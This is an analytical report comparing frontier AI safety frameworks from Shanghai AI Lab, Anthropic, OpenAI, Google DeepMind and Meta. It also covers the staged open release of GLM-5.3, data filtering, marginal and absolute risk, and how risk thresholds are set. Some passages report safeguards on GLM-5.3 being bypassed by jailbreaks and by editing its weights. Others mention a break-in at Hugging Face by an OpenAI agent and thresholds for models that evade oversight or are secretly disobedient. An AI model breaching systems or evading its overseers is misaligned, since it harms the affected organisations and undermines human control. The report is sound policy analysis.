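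Their study also gives reason to expect less from filtering. OpenAI had filtered out some hazardous biology text and roughly halved several other biology datasets, yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as a similar OpenAI model trained without that reduction. This is consistent with the results of O'Brien and colleagues, who removed nearly everything their filter flagged, because a large model can presumably still learn a fact from half as many textbooks. But a developer can't count filtering as a safeguard without testing how much hazardous knowledge remains in the model.

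Tse and colleagues cite two other studies that also found filtering durable. Methods that make a finished model "forget" have been less durable, and in one case further training on ten unrelated examples restored the knowledge. In July 2026, researchers reported a way to store selected abilities in separate modules that a developer could leave out of the release, but they have shown this only at small scale.

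For cyberattacks, it's much less clear what a developer should filter. Code that teaches a model to repair software can also help it learn to break in. Some of the danger may also come from later training. Z.AI built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as its predecessor and said the new model's hacking ability came from additional training on tasks, so filtering the base model's training data wouldn't have been enough.

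### The release of GLM-5.3

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. By Z.AI's own figures, which nobody had independently verified, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on finding software flaws, slightly above the 83.8% scored by Anthropic's Mythos 5. On turning flaws into working attacks, it scored 54.4%, well below Mythos 5's 78.0%. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations.

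Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying an open release. Tse and colleagues later used the release as their example of good practice. In their account, vetted security partners tested the model first, the company then widened access through Z.AI's servers, and it published the weights only when its safety evaluations were complete.

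Z.AI co-wrote the companion, so it helped describe its own release as an example for others. The companion's only source for this account is Z.AI's announcement of 14 August, which can't show what the company did in the following two weeks. The stages may also have overlapped. SemiAnalysis wrote before the weights were public that initial access was through Z.AI's own servers and its coding products, with no separate stage for partners.

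Still, the delay was useful because Z.AI could monitor users and close accounts for two more weeks, and security partners had time to look for flaws in important software. Z.AI also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. The company said its GLM models had already found more than 2,400 security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But it acknowledged that it couldn't control how people used or modified the model once the weights were released.

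Z.AI released the weights about two weeks later, as promised, according to ilsoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, then used simple techniques to get past the published model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's protected Claude models. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that Anthropic's researchers also altered the weights to weaken the refusals, and that the model could still do most of its normal work.

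Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and has an obvious interest in this conclusion. But Irregular's results also point to it. Irregular asked the official version of GLM-5.3 to carry out thirteen simulated attacks, and the model refused none of them. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

The lack of refusals suggests that the two weeks didn't produce a safeguard that would matter much after release. It doesn't prove that Z.AI did nothing, because the company had said the safeguards would distinguish attacks from legitimate security work, and a simulated attack can look like an authorised test. A staged release lowers the risk only if something improves between the stages, whether in the model or in the software it might attack. The companion would be more useful if it required developers to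 say beforehand what has to improve and how they'll measure it.

### Small steps, one after another

The case for open release is nonetheless strong. Guardrails on American frontier models hindered Hugging Face's investigation of the break-in by OpenAI's agent, so the company used GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' records to another company. Researchers can check a developer's claims, and people can adapt a model to a language that large companies neglect. Tse and colleagues also value open weights for spreading power beyond a few rich firms and countries. They cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which accepts that such benefits may outweigh the additional risk.

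Supporters of openness often argue from marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that of existing tools. If criminals can already download an equally good model, withholding another one achieves little. OpenAI used this argument for gpt-oss, since on most biology tests some other open model already scored at or near its level. Wallace and colleagues trained only gpt-oss for malicious use, so the comparison was a bit rough. They note that this underestimates the other models' abilities, so the true difference may have been smaller.

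The result depends heavily on which tools the developer counts as existing. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced a working attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 56, so GLM-5.3 seems to add almost nothing if Mythos Preview counts. But Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to selected defenders, so most criminals couldn't use it. The relevant comparison for them is the best model they could already get, and GLM-5.3 was considerably better. The same reasoning applies to benefits, since a new model adds little for hospitals and researchers if a nearly identical open one is already available.

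Tse and colleagues use marginal risk to decide how much testing a release needs. A model that surpasses the best closed models gets the most intensive testing, one that matches them gets standard tests, and one well below them gets a lighter check. This saves effort, but the best closed models keep improving. AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 trailed them in hacking by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released from January to September 2025. Open models that stay a few months behind will eventually be as dangerous as today's most restricted models, so developers also need a fixed limit on absolute risk.

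Open releases also follow each other quickly. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, judged in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. CAISI then found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was better at developing attacks, and by September it ranked GLM-5.3 first among open models in cyber capabilities.

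Suppose (again with invented figures) that existing open models lead to 10 serious attacks a year and that society can absorb 15. Three developers each release a model that adds two more a year. The total rises to 12, then 14, then 16, so the third release crosses the limit even though it adds no more risk than the others. If each developer looks only at marginal risk, all three will approve their releases.

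Wallace and colleagues warn of this problem and say that developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk. If the third developer in the example periodically reviewed cumulative risk, as Tse and colleagues recommend, it would find that it should stop. It would probably object, reasonably, that its competitors had used up the allowable risk. A limit on total risk has to cover all developers at once, and no developer can impose such a limit on the others.

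## How do the frameworks of other labs differ from the Shanghai one?

Like the Shanghai framework's developers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all plan for extra safeguards on a model that could help a novice make a known biological weapon. They differ on what counts as proof that the safeguards work, whether a model's setting affects its classification, and what a company may do once a rival has released a similar model with weaker safeguards.

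The companies revise their frameworks often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, its fourth revision since a complete rewrite in February. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on 17 April, and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* reached its second version on 7 April.

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the oldest of the four. OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, cites the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that the company's Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking, as defined in version 2.

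### One biology model under five frameworks

Suppose a developer has trained a chat model but not yet added safeguards. In a trial, people with an undergraduate science degree use it to plan the production of a known pathogen and do far better than a group with only a search engine. The developer wants to sell access through a website and keep the weights private.

Under the Shanghai framework, this model has crossed a yellow line, and launching it without safeguards would probably cross the red line for biology. The developer could release it, with authorisation, only after filters, identity checks and customer oversight had brought it into the yellow zone.

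OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical, in three "Tracked Categories": biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. It defines High in biology almost exactly as meaningful help for novices with a known threat, and reserves Critical for abilities such as helping an expert develop a dangerous new agent. At High, OpenAI can continue development under stronger security, but before release it needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At Critical, it also needs safeguards during development. Internal safety advisers review the evidence and make a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. The Decoder reports that this evidence includes a Safeguards Report, which OpenAI introduced in 2025 to assess how well its protections work.

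Anthropic's threshold also fits the model closely, since it covers models that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree. Anthropic plans to keep its "ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections" on such models. These include programs that screen requests and answers, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and security for the weights.

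Anthropic separates its own plan from its recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends that a developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the model or by stealing it. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but doesn't guarantee it. It publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those already analysed.

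Google DeepMind classifies a model by how much harm the pathogen could do. A model reaches a Critical Capability Level if its help would add to expected harm at a "severe" scale. It reaches only a Tracked Capability Level, a category that Google DeepMind (2025) added in an April 2026 update, if the likely attacks would be significant but not severe. A disease that spreads between people would presumably fall in the higher class, and a toxin that could poison one building in the lower.

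At either level, Google DeepMind must judge the residual risk acceptable before release. For the Critical level, it also requires a safety case and recommends "Security Level 2+" for the weights. This is the second of the five security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute, plus protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, calls this a higher standard than the previous version's.

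Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of known "medium-impact" biological or chemical weapons to people with low or moderate skill. If releasing a model could "substantially contribute" to a scenario that leads to one of these outcomes, Meta rates the model High and must reduce the risk to "moderate or lower" before release.

Of the four frameworks, only Meta's gives a pass mark for refusals. On BioTIER, a test of dangerous biology requests, the model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time under typical jailbreaking attacks. A model could therefore pass even if an attack got a harmful answer to 60% of the requests. That seems lenient for a threat from novices, who can copy a published attack without understanding it. Meta describes the figures as illustrative and says it may raise them, but publishing them gives outsiders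 something specific to dispute.

All five frameworks would therefore allow the website launch if the safeguards worked. If they didn't, the OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Shanghai frameworks would require the developer to hold the model back. Launching without ASL-3 protections would go against Anthropic's stated plan, but no rule in its policy would stop the company from developing the model further.

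### The frameworks side by side

| | Shanghai, version 2.0 | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Meta, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domains | Cyber offence, biology, chemistry, persuasion, loss of control | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Biology and chemistry, hacking, AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, manipulation, AI research and misalignment | Hacking, chemistry and biology, loss of control |
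| What a threshold measures | Unacceptable outcomes and early warnings of them | Mostly capability, sometimes how people use the model | Capability | Mostly capability before safeguards | Contribution to a threat scenario in a planned deployment |
| Named levels | Green, yellow and red zones | Four separate thresholds | High, Critical | Tracked and Critical Capability Levels | Moderate or lower, High, Critical |
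| Safeguards for the biology model | Filters, identity checks, oversight of deployment | ASL-3 protections | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk, stronger security | Tailored safeguards, safety case, Security Level 2+ | Refusals and filters that bring the risk down to moderate, tighter access to weights |
| Who decides | A body that the developer chooses | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Leadership, after advice from safety advisers | "The appropriate governance function" | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk |
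| Outside review | Audits recommended for the most capable open-weight models | Compulsory in a few cases, plus a yearly check on procedure | Mostly at OpenAI's discretion | Where appropriate | Where appropriate |
| Conditions for stopping | Suspension of development, deployment or both in the red zone | Delay of models that can automate AI research, in two situations | No release at High without safeguards, and a halt to development at Critical until OpenAI has defined adequate ones | No external release until the residual risk is acceptable | No release until the risk is moderate, and no further development at Critical unless risks are acceptable |

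Anthropic has the most detailed rules on outside review, but they would not require a review for the biology model. They require one only when a Risk Report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information needed to assess the risk. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the company's directors, can also request a review of any report. The trustees must approve the reviewers, who can't have a financial interest in Anthropic.

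Meta and Anthropic name the positions that decide on a release, so outsiders know whom to blame for a bad decision. Google DeepMind's framework refers to an "appropriate governance function", which could be anything from a board committee to a manager.

### Capability alone, or capability in its setting?

OpenAI and Google DeepMind first assess what the model can do, then consider the setting when they choose safeguards. In the Shanghai framework, the deployment environment and the threat source help determine whether the model has crossed a line.

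Meta's approach is closest to the Shanghai one, because it rates a model separately for each planned kind of release. To assess hacking risk, Meta tests the base model if only its employees will use it. If customers will use the model, Meta adds tools and other software that could make it more effective, and for an open-weight release it also trains the model further. A model that solves less than 75% of simple hacking challenges in every category, with ten attempts at each, counts as moderate risk or lower. The same model could therefore score 70% with tools and pass the test for release on a website, then score 85% after further training and need harder tests before Meta could publish its weights.

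Anthropic has a biology threshold based on what a model could help people do, and a threshold for misaligned AI that covers systems people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. Anthropic could cross the second threshold by giving an existing model control over more of the company's computers, without making the model more capable. This makes sense for loss of control, since a model that nobody relies on and that can't reach anything important has few opportunities for sabotage.

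Google DeepMind bases its first warning for the same threat on what a model can do. A model reaches the Tracked level when it understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out its significantly undermining human control. A model could reach this level even if no one were using it. Once a model reached it, Google DeepMind would examine how its own staff use the model.

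To see what is at stake, suppose the developer offers the biology model only to 300 vaccine laboratories it has vetted. It expects these customers to cause one attack in 1,000 years, which looks like a case for the green zone. But thieves have a 1 in 20 chance each year of stealing the weights, and a theft would lead to one attack on average. The expected rate from theft is then one attack in 20 years, 50 times the rate from customers. (All the figures are invented.)

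Under a capability threshold such as Google DeepMind's, the recommendation for weight security applies whoever the customers are. The Shanghai method can lead to the same recommendation, but only if the developer considers that the model might run on the computer of someone who stole it. A developer that looked only at the intended setting would see no need for expensive security.

Capability thresholds can also miss the added risk from giving more people access to a model. Google DeepMind repeats its full capability assessment for a later version of a model if that version has meaningful new capabilities, or performs materially better, in a way that could undermine the earlier case for its safety. Opening an unchanged model to a thousand times as many people meets neither condition. The company has to identify the extra risk when it reviews the deployment, where it may consider the scope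 of the release among other factors.

On balance, it seems safer to let capability trigger the review and to use the deployment setting to choose the safeguards. A developer can test a capability, but assessing the setting partly requires predicting how customers and criminals will behave, and the developer has a commercial incentive to predict optimistically. The Shanghai framework allows this approach if the developer records a yellow-line warning as soon as tests reveal the capability, whatever the planned release.

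### When a competitor is less careful

Safeguards take money and time. OpenAI's new monitoring of its most capable training runs adds roughly 20% to the computation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. A company that adopts such safeguards will ask what it gains if a rival doesn't adopt them.

OpenAI may relax its own requirements if a rival releases, for example, an equally capable biology model with a filter that anyone can get past. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would even consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one. Before relaxing its requirements, OpenAI must confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

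Google DeepMind routinely considers rival models when judging residual risk. It reasons that if another public model is similarly capable and has few mitigations, releasing its own probably adds little risk. It may also accept weaker security for its model weights if other companies protect similar models no better. Unlike OpenAI, it doesn't require itself to announce when it has used this argument.

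Anthropic can also argue that its models add little marginal risk, but under more oversight. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. When Anthropic relies on this argument and considers industry-wide risk high, it must also explain how its models compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. In any case, it promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the marginal risk is small.

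Meta's framework has no such clause. A model rated High must have its risk reduced to moderate or lower, whatever other companies do. Competitors may still influence the rating, because testers have to measure how much a model helps by comparing its users with people who have other resources, which could include competitors' models.

Suppose novices complete 10% of a task with the internet alone, 50% with a rival's model and 55% with a new model. The new model adds 45 percentage points compared with the internet, but only 5 compared with the rival's model. Google DeepMind compares with a world without generative AI, and OpenAI with the tools of 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing with the best AI models of 2023. These baselines stay the same when a competitor releases a dangerous model. Meta also leaves out general-purpose AI when it decides which outcomes belong in its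 framework. In its definition of an uplift study, however, the comparison group has access to "existing AI models", so a rival's careless release could make Meta's model look safer than it would have a year earlier.

Companies can calculate marginal risk honestly and still all keep weak safeguards. Suppose two companies offer equally helpful models with equally bad filters, and criminals using them carry out two attacks a year. If one company repairs its filter, the criminals switch to the other model and there are still two attacks. Each company can truthfully say that its model adds almost no risk, although the attacks would nearly stop if both repaired their filters. OpenAI's condition that it must stay stricter than the rival helps somewhat, but a company can meet it by being only slightly stricter than the worst one.

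The Shanghai red lines concern outcomes, and an epidemic is just as unacceptable if two companies contributed to it. But the published red line for biology refers to "lowering barriers" without giving a baseline. A developer could argue that a rival's model has already lowered the barrier and that its own model doesn't lower it further. Adding a fixed baseline, such as the tools available before generative AI, would rule out this argument.

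### Why Anthropic dropped its pause pledge

Anthropic's policy used to require it to stop in some circumstances, whatever its competitors did. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, says in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable.

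Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 24 February, replaced that commitment with promises that depend on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that pass Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, it will delay its own until its safety measures are at least as good as theirs.

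These promises don't cover the situation that seems most likely in a close race, where a competitor is just behind and its safety measures are poor or unknown. The old pledge would have required Anthropic to stop in that situation if its own safeguards were inadequate, but the new policy doesn't. The new promises to delay also don't cover the biology model, since helping a novice with a pathogen is very different from automating AI research.

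Anthropic's explanation is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

An example, again with invented figures, supports part of this reasoning. Suppose Anthropic needs six months to build proper safeguards. If its nearest competitor is 18 months behind, a pause delays the dangerous capability by six months, and it then arrives with good protection. If the competitor is two months behind, the pause delays the capability by only two months, and protection then depends on the competitor's safeguards. The old pledge made no distinction between these cases.

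Critics reply that the old policy read as an unconditional promise. They say Anthropic could have written from the beginning that it would stop only if others did, so that employees, customers and governments knew what they were relying on. The critics have a good point, because people mainly want a pledge to stop for when stopping would hurt the company. By Anthropic's account, it withdrew the promise before it faced the dilemma.

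The new conditions are also harder to check. To apply the old pledge, Anthropic had to judge its own models and safeguards, which it could examine freely. Now it also needs "clear evidence" about other companies' secret, unreleased models. It concedes that it often won't know whether one of its scenarios applies and will have to use its best judgement. An outsider who believes Anthropic should be delaying a model would find that very hard to prove.

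Anthropic (2026) notes in its change log that version 3.1 made clearer that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate. The current text adds that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. This allows the company to make good decisions, but a company without a framework is equally free to pause.

The disagreement depends largely on what competitors would do during a pause. If they would overtake the company that stopped, Anthropic is probably right that stopping alone achieves little. But the old pledge was worth more than Anthropic now allows if a public halt by a leading company would lead others to slow down or governments to step in. The Next Web reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. This is weak evidence that a leading company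 can stop some work and remain competitive, though a hard safety problem might take much longer than two weeks to solve.

Meta, like Anthropic, has moved from prohibitions towards conditions. In its first framework, Meta's measure for a Critical model was "Stop", and for a High model "Do not release". In April 2026 it changed these to "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations". Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new framework "more rigorous". Its triggers are more rigorous, because a model now only has to contribute substantially to a threat scenario, where before it had to be essential to it. More models will therefore reach the High level, but Meta has more ways to go ahead with them.

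### Where the Shanghai framework borrows, and where it is vaguer

Shanghai AI Lab openly built on the American frameworks and intended its yellow line to complement policies like Anthropic's. Some later American changes resemble the Shanghai design. Google DeepMind uses Tracked Capability Levels to prompt action at a lower level of danger, and "alert thresholds" to flag a model that might reach a Critical level before the next assessment. Meta defines catastrophic outcomes and works back to threat scenarios, much as Shanghai AI Lab does with its red and yellow lines. The companies may well have reached these ideas independently, because anyone who wants to prevent an outcome needs a warning before it happens.

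The Shanghai framework covers more kinds of harm than its counterparts. Developers who follow it should look for accidents and systemic risks. It has a red line for persuasion, where Google DeepMind has only an "exploratory" level. It also has a red line for cyber offence, while none of Anthropic's four thresholds is specifically about hacking.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't include all the risks that OpenAI covers. When OpenAI dropped persuasion from it, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion may well need a response from society, but that this doesn't excuse the developer. OpenAI has since covered the subject in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has risk tiers for the four risks named in the EU Code of Practice: harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyber offence and weapons.

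The American companies pay more attention to AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's threshold is met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI appears to have doubled the rate of progress, so that two years' progress happens in one. For example, if the combined growth in computing power and efficiency used to be ninefold a year, it would have to reach about 81-fold. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have thresholds for the same danger, and Meta worries that new abilities could appear faster than its staff can test them.

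In version 1.0 of the Shanghai framework, "uncontrolled AI R&D" meant that a model was secretly disobedient. An obedient model that doubled the speed of research would cross Anthropic's threshold without clearly crossing any line in the Shanghai framework. This is a serious omission if such a model could help its developer cross several other thresholds between two rounds of tests.

The Shanghai framework is also less specific about responsibilities, timing and security. Meta names the two officers who can approve a release, Anthropic sets a timetable for its reports, and Google DeepMind recommends a level of weight security for each Critical Capability Level. A framework written for many developers can't name their officers, but it could require each developer to name who approves releases. A developer that adopts the Shanghai framework has to settle these details itself, and could reasonably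 copy them from the other three frameworks.

The Shanghai framework is the firmest of the five on stopping, because its rule for the red zone has no exception for a developer whose rivals are close behind. Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI can take this position more easily, however, because a suspension would mostly burden other companies.

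## How well founded are the thresholds?

The thresholds in frontier AI frameworks are reasonable triggers for further testing or more safeguards, but they are poor measures of how likely a catastrophe is. Getting from a test score to a judgement about deaths takes several inferences, each supported by less evidence than the one before.

### From a test score to a death toll

Suppose the chat model that is very good at biology scores 80% on a test of laboratory skills, and its developer wants to know whether releasing it could lead to an epidemic. The developer has to judge whether the score reflects the model's real ability, whether people who want to cause harm would use that ability, how much more often they would succeed with it, and how many people each successful attack would kill.

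Developers have the most evidence about real ability, but even that evidence is uncertain. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points out that testers may give a model fewer attempts, less computing time or worse tools than later users will have. For example, a model that solves a problem one time in ten has about a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. Scores can also change with small differences in how a question is worded, so two careful laboratories may get different results for the same model.

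Researchers use uplift studies to measure how much a model helps people. One group plans a mock attack using only the internet, while a second group also has a language model. Experts then grade the plans on qualities such as accuracy and completeness. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends such studies for weapons risks. They test what people can do with a model much more directly than multiple-choice tests do, but volunteers may try less hard than a terrorist who has a year to prepare, and a good written plan doesn't show that someone could produce a pathogen. According to *Open Problems*, companies often neglect to study how much their models help human users, even in hacking.

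Developers know much less about how many people would attempt an attack. They could at least track changes in attackers' skills and resources, but few have promised to. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, examined twelve companies' frameworks. Ten scored 10% or less for monitoring such changes.

The last inferences depend mostly on factors outside the model. An attacker with perfect instructions still needs materials, and the death toll depends on how quickly doctors notice the outbreak. Raman and colleagues accept that a novice's knowledge of weapons might be tolerable if the materials were impossible to get. They set a cautious limit anyway, because nobody has reliable estimates.

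Estimates of pandemic risk were already very uncertain without AI. Raman and colleagues cite a study by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which estimated that accidental releases from laboratories could cause a global pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years, killing up to 80 million people. If each pandemic killed 80 million, the average would be about 6,000 to 140,000 deaths a year. Other specialists heavily contested Gryphon's estimates because they rested on so many assumptions.

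### The case for explicit limits

Other dangerous industries state how much harm they will accept. American aviation rules allow failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing at most once per billion flight hours. For a single aircraft, that is about one failure in 114,155 years of continuous flying, according to *Safety Frameworks and Standards*. *Open Problems* reports that British nuclear limits class a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as "unacceptable" and one below 1 in a million as "broadly acceptable".

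An invented example shows what a risk threshold adds to a capability threshold. Suppose people attempt ten biological attacks a year, and each success kills 1,000 people. A new model makes each attempt 25% more likely to succeed. How many more people die each year depends on how likely the attempts were to succeed before.

| | Attackers succeed 1% of the time | Attackers succeed 0.1% of the time |
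|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths per year without the model | 100 | 10 |
| Expected deaths per year with the model | 125 | 12.5 |
| Deaths the model adds | 25 | 2.5 |

The model is the same in both columns and would get the same score on any test. It would therefore fall on the same side of any capability threshold in both cases, although it does ten times as much harm in one as in the other. A limit of, say, ten additional deaths a year would separate the two cases.

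SaferAI gives another reason for explicit limits. A company that doesn't state how much risk it accepts still sets a limit indirectly through its choice of safeguards, and outsiders can't easily challenge that unwritten limit or notice when the company raises it.

Explicit limits would also make it possible to compare risks across domains. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* found it unclear whether the levels in company frameworks correspond to equal risks in different domains. A "High" rating in biology might mean a hundred times as many expected deaths as a "High" rating in hacking, and a reader would have no way to tell.

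The usual reply is that AI developers don't have the data. Aviation engineers can't watch an aircraft for 114,155 years, but they can measure how often each part fails and use that to calculate the failure rate of the whole aircraft, as the waterworks did with its valves. In the example above, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the deaths per success are all guesses. If each could be three times too high or too low, the true number of deaths a year without the model could be anywhere from about 4 to 2,700. A developer that wanted to release the model could pick the guesses that suited it. Its managers could also see a precise-looking number and think they knew more than they did.

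This is a good reason not to treat an estimate as final, but a weak reason not to make one. If society would accept only one death a year, every value between 4 and 2,700 is too high, so the developer doesn't need a better estimate. Writing the estimate down also shows which guess matters most and lets other people dispute it.

Researchers have begun to do this. *Open Problems* describes a method that breaks an attack into steps, estimates how often attackers complete each step without AI, and then uses benchmark results and other indicators to estimate how AI changes those rates. Researchers have applied it to nine models of cyber risk. Hacking is a sensible place to start because ordinary cyberattacks are common. The method is much harder to apply to loss of control, because there is no history from which to estimate the starting rates.

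### Twenty-five per cent of what?

Raman and colleagues, mostly at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, tried to set usable limits without waiting for better data. They wanted thresholds that are "good, not perfect" and err on the side of safety. In their proposal, a model poses an intolerable risk if it raises an attacker's chance of success by at least 25 percentage points at any stage of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. A rise of 25 points in the accuracy or completeness of an attack plan also counts. If testers compare results with human experts instead, a model reaches the limit when it takes a novice halfway to expert level, provided the gain is at least 10 points.

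A rise of 25 percentage points is much larger than the 25% rise in the example. If the model raised the chance of success from 1% to 26%, expected deaths would go from 100 a year to 2,600. If testers rated the attack as a whole, a model that raised the chance from 1% to 20% would stay under the limit, even though expected deaths would reach 2,000 a year.

Rating each stage separately helps, but not always enough. Suppose only 2% of attackers get through the hardest stage, and a model raises this to 20%. The whole attack becomes ten times as likely to succeed, although the success rate at that stage rises by only 18 percentage points. The halfway rule would catch this model if experts got through the same stage 30% of the time, because halfway from 2% to 30% is 16%. A developer that tests bottlenecks should therefore look at the ratio between the success rates as well as the difference.

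A 25-point limit has the advantage of being measurable. An uplift study needs about 40 people in each group to detect a rise from 10% to 35%, but about 28,000 in each group to detect a rise from 1% to 1.25%. (Both figures assume the usual trial standards of an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm.) No developer will recruit 56,000 people for a study that involves planning biological attacks. A threshold low enough to reflect the expected deaths may therefore be impossible to test directly, which is a practical reason to use a cruder one.

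Small studies also leave a wide range of possible results. Suppose one finds a rise of 15 points, give or take 18. The best estimate is below the limit, but the true rise could be as high as 33 points. Raman and colleagues say that developers should run a larger study when the range includes the limit. This rule is useful because without it a developer could pass by running a study too small to detect a rise.

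They also recommend setting some thresholds without taking a model's safeguards into account, because users can get around almost all safeguards. For open-weight models, they recommend more cautious limits.

### What outside reviewers found

Four outside assessments bear on how well developers justify their thresholds, and none of them scored the Shanghai framework.

| Assessment | What the reviewers examined | Method | Shanghai framework |
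|---|---|---|---|
| Raman and colleagues (early 2025) | Policies and research on intolerable risks | Literature review, expert workshops and proposed limits | Not yet published |
| *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (October 2025) | Five companies' frameworks | Comparison with international standards, without scores | Not included |
| *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) | Twelve companies' frameworks | Scores on 65 weighted criteria | Not included |
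| *Open Problems* (2026) | Research on each stage of risk management | Literature review, without scores | Cited as one of several proposals |

SaferAI's review is the most detailed. SaferAI adapted its criteria from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and published a reason for each of the 780 scores it gave to twelve companies. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, so most could improve a lot by adopting their rivals' practices.

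The highest score any company received for thresholds was 39%, lower than the top score in any other part of the review, which suggests that nobody in the industry has worked out how to set them well. No company stated the risk it would accept as a combination of severity and probability. OpenAI, for instance, defines severe harm in deaths and dollars but doesn't say what probability of such harm it would accept. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for numerical capability thresholds, because they relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift".

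SaferAI wants developers to pair each warning threshold with a required strength of safeguards, and to explain why the pair keeps the risk within the limit. In the invented example, a model raises attackers' chance of success from 1% to 5%, which adds 400 deaths a year. If the limit is 40 added deaths, the safeguards must keep the model's help from nine in ten attackers. A developer could then test whether the safeguards do this. None of the twelve companies scored above 50% for this justification.

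These marks need to be read with care. SaferAI scored documents instead of behaviour, and it checked whether a framework contains a threshold, not whether the threshold is in the right place. A company could therefore earn a good mark for a precise limit that was far too high. The marks also depend on the choice of criteria. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch, which also considers what companies do, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework, which came third.

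Some of the scores are also out of date. SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, before the February 2026 rewrite. It found that no company had set a measurable standard such as a minimum refusal rate, but Meta published one in April 2026.

*Safety Frameworks and Standards*, a paper by Oxford researchers, reaches a similar conclusion about Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta, but doesn't give scores. It adds that companies often don't explain how they combine the results of several tests. It also finds that some companies begin with a quick check for warning signs and do a deeper assessment only if they find some, which saves effort when there are many dangers to cover. General standards mostly lack this two-stage approach.

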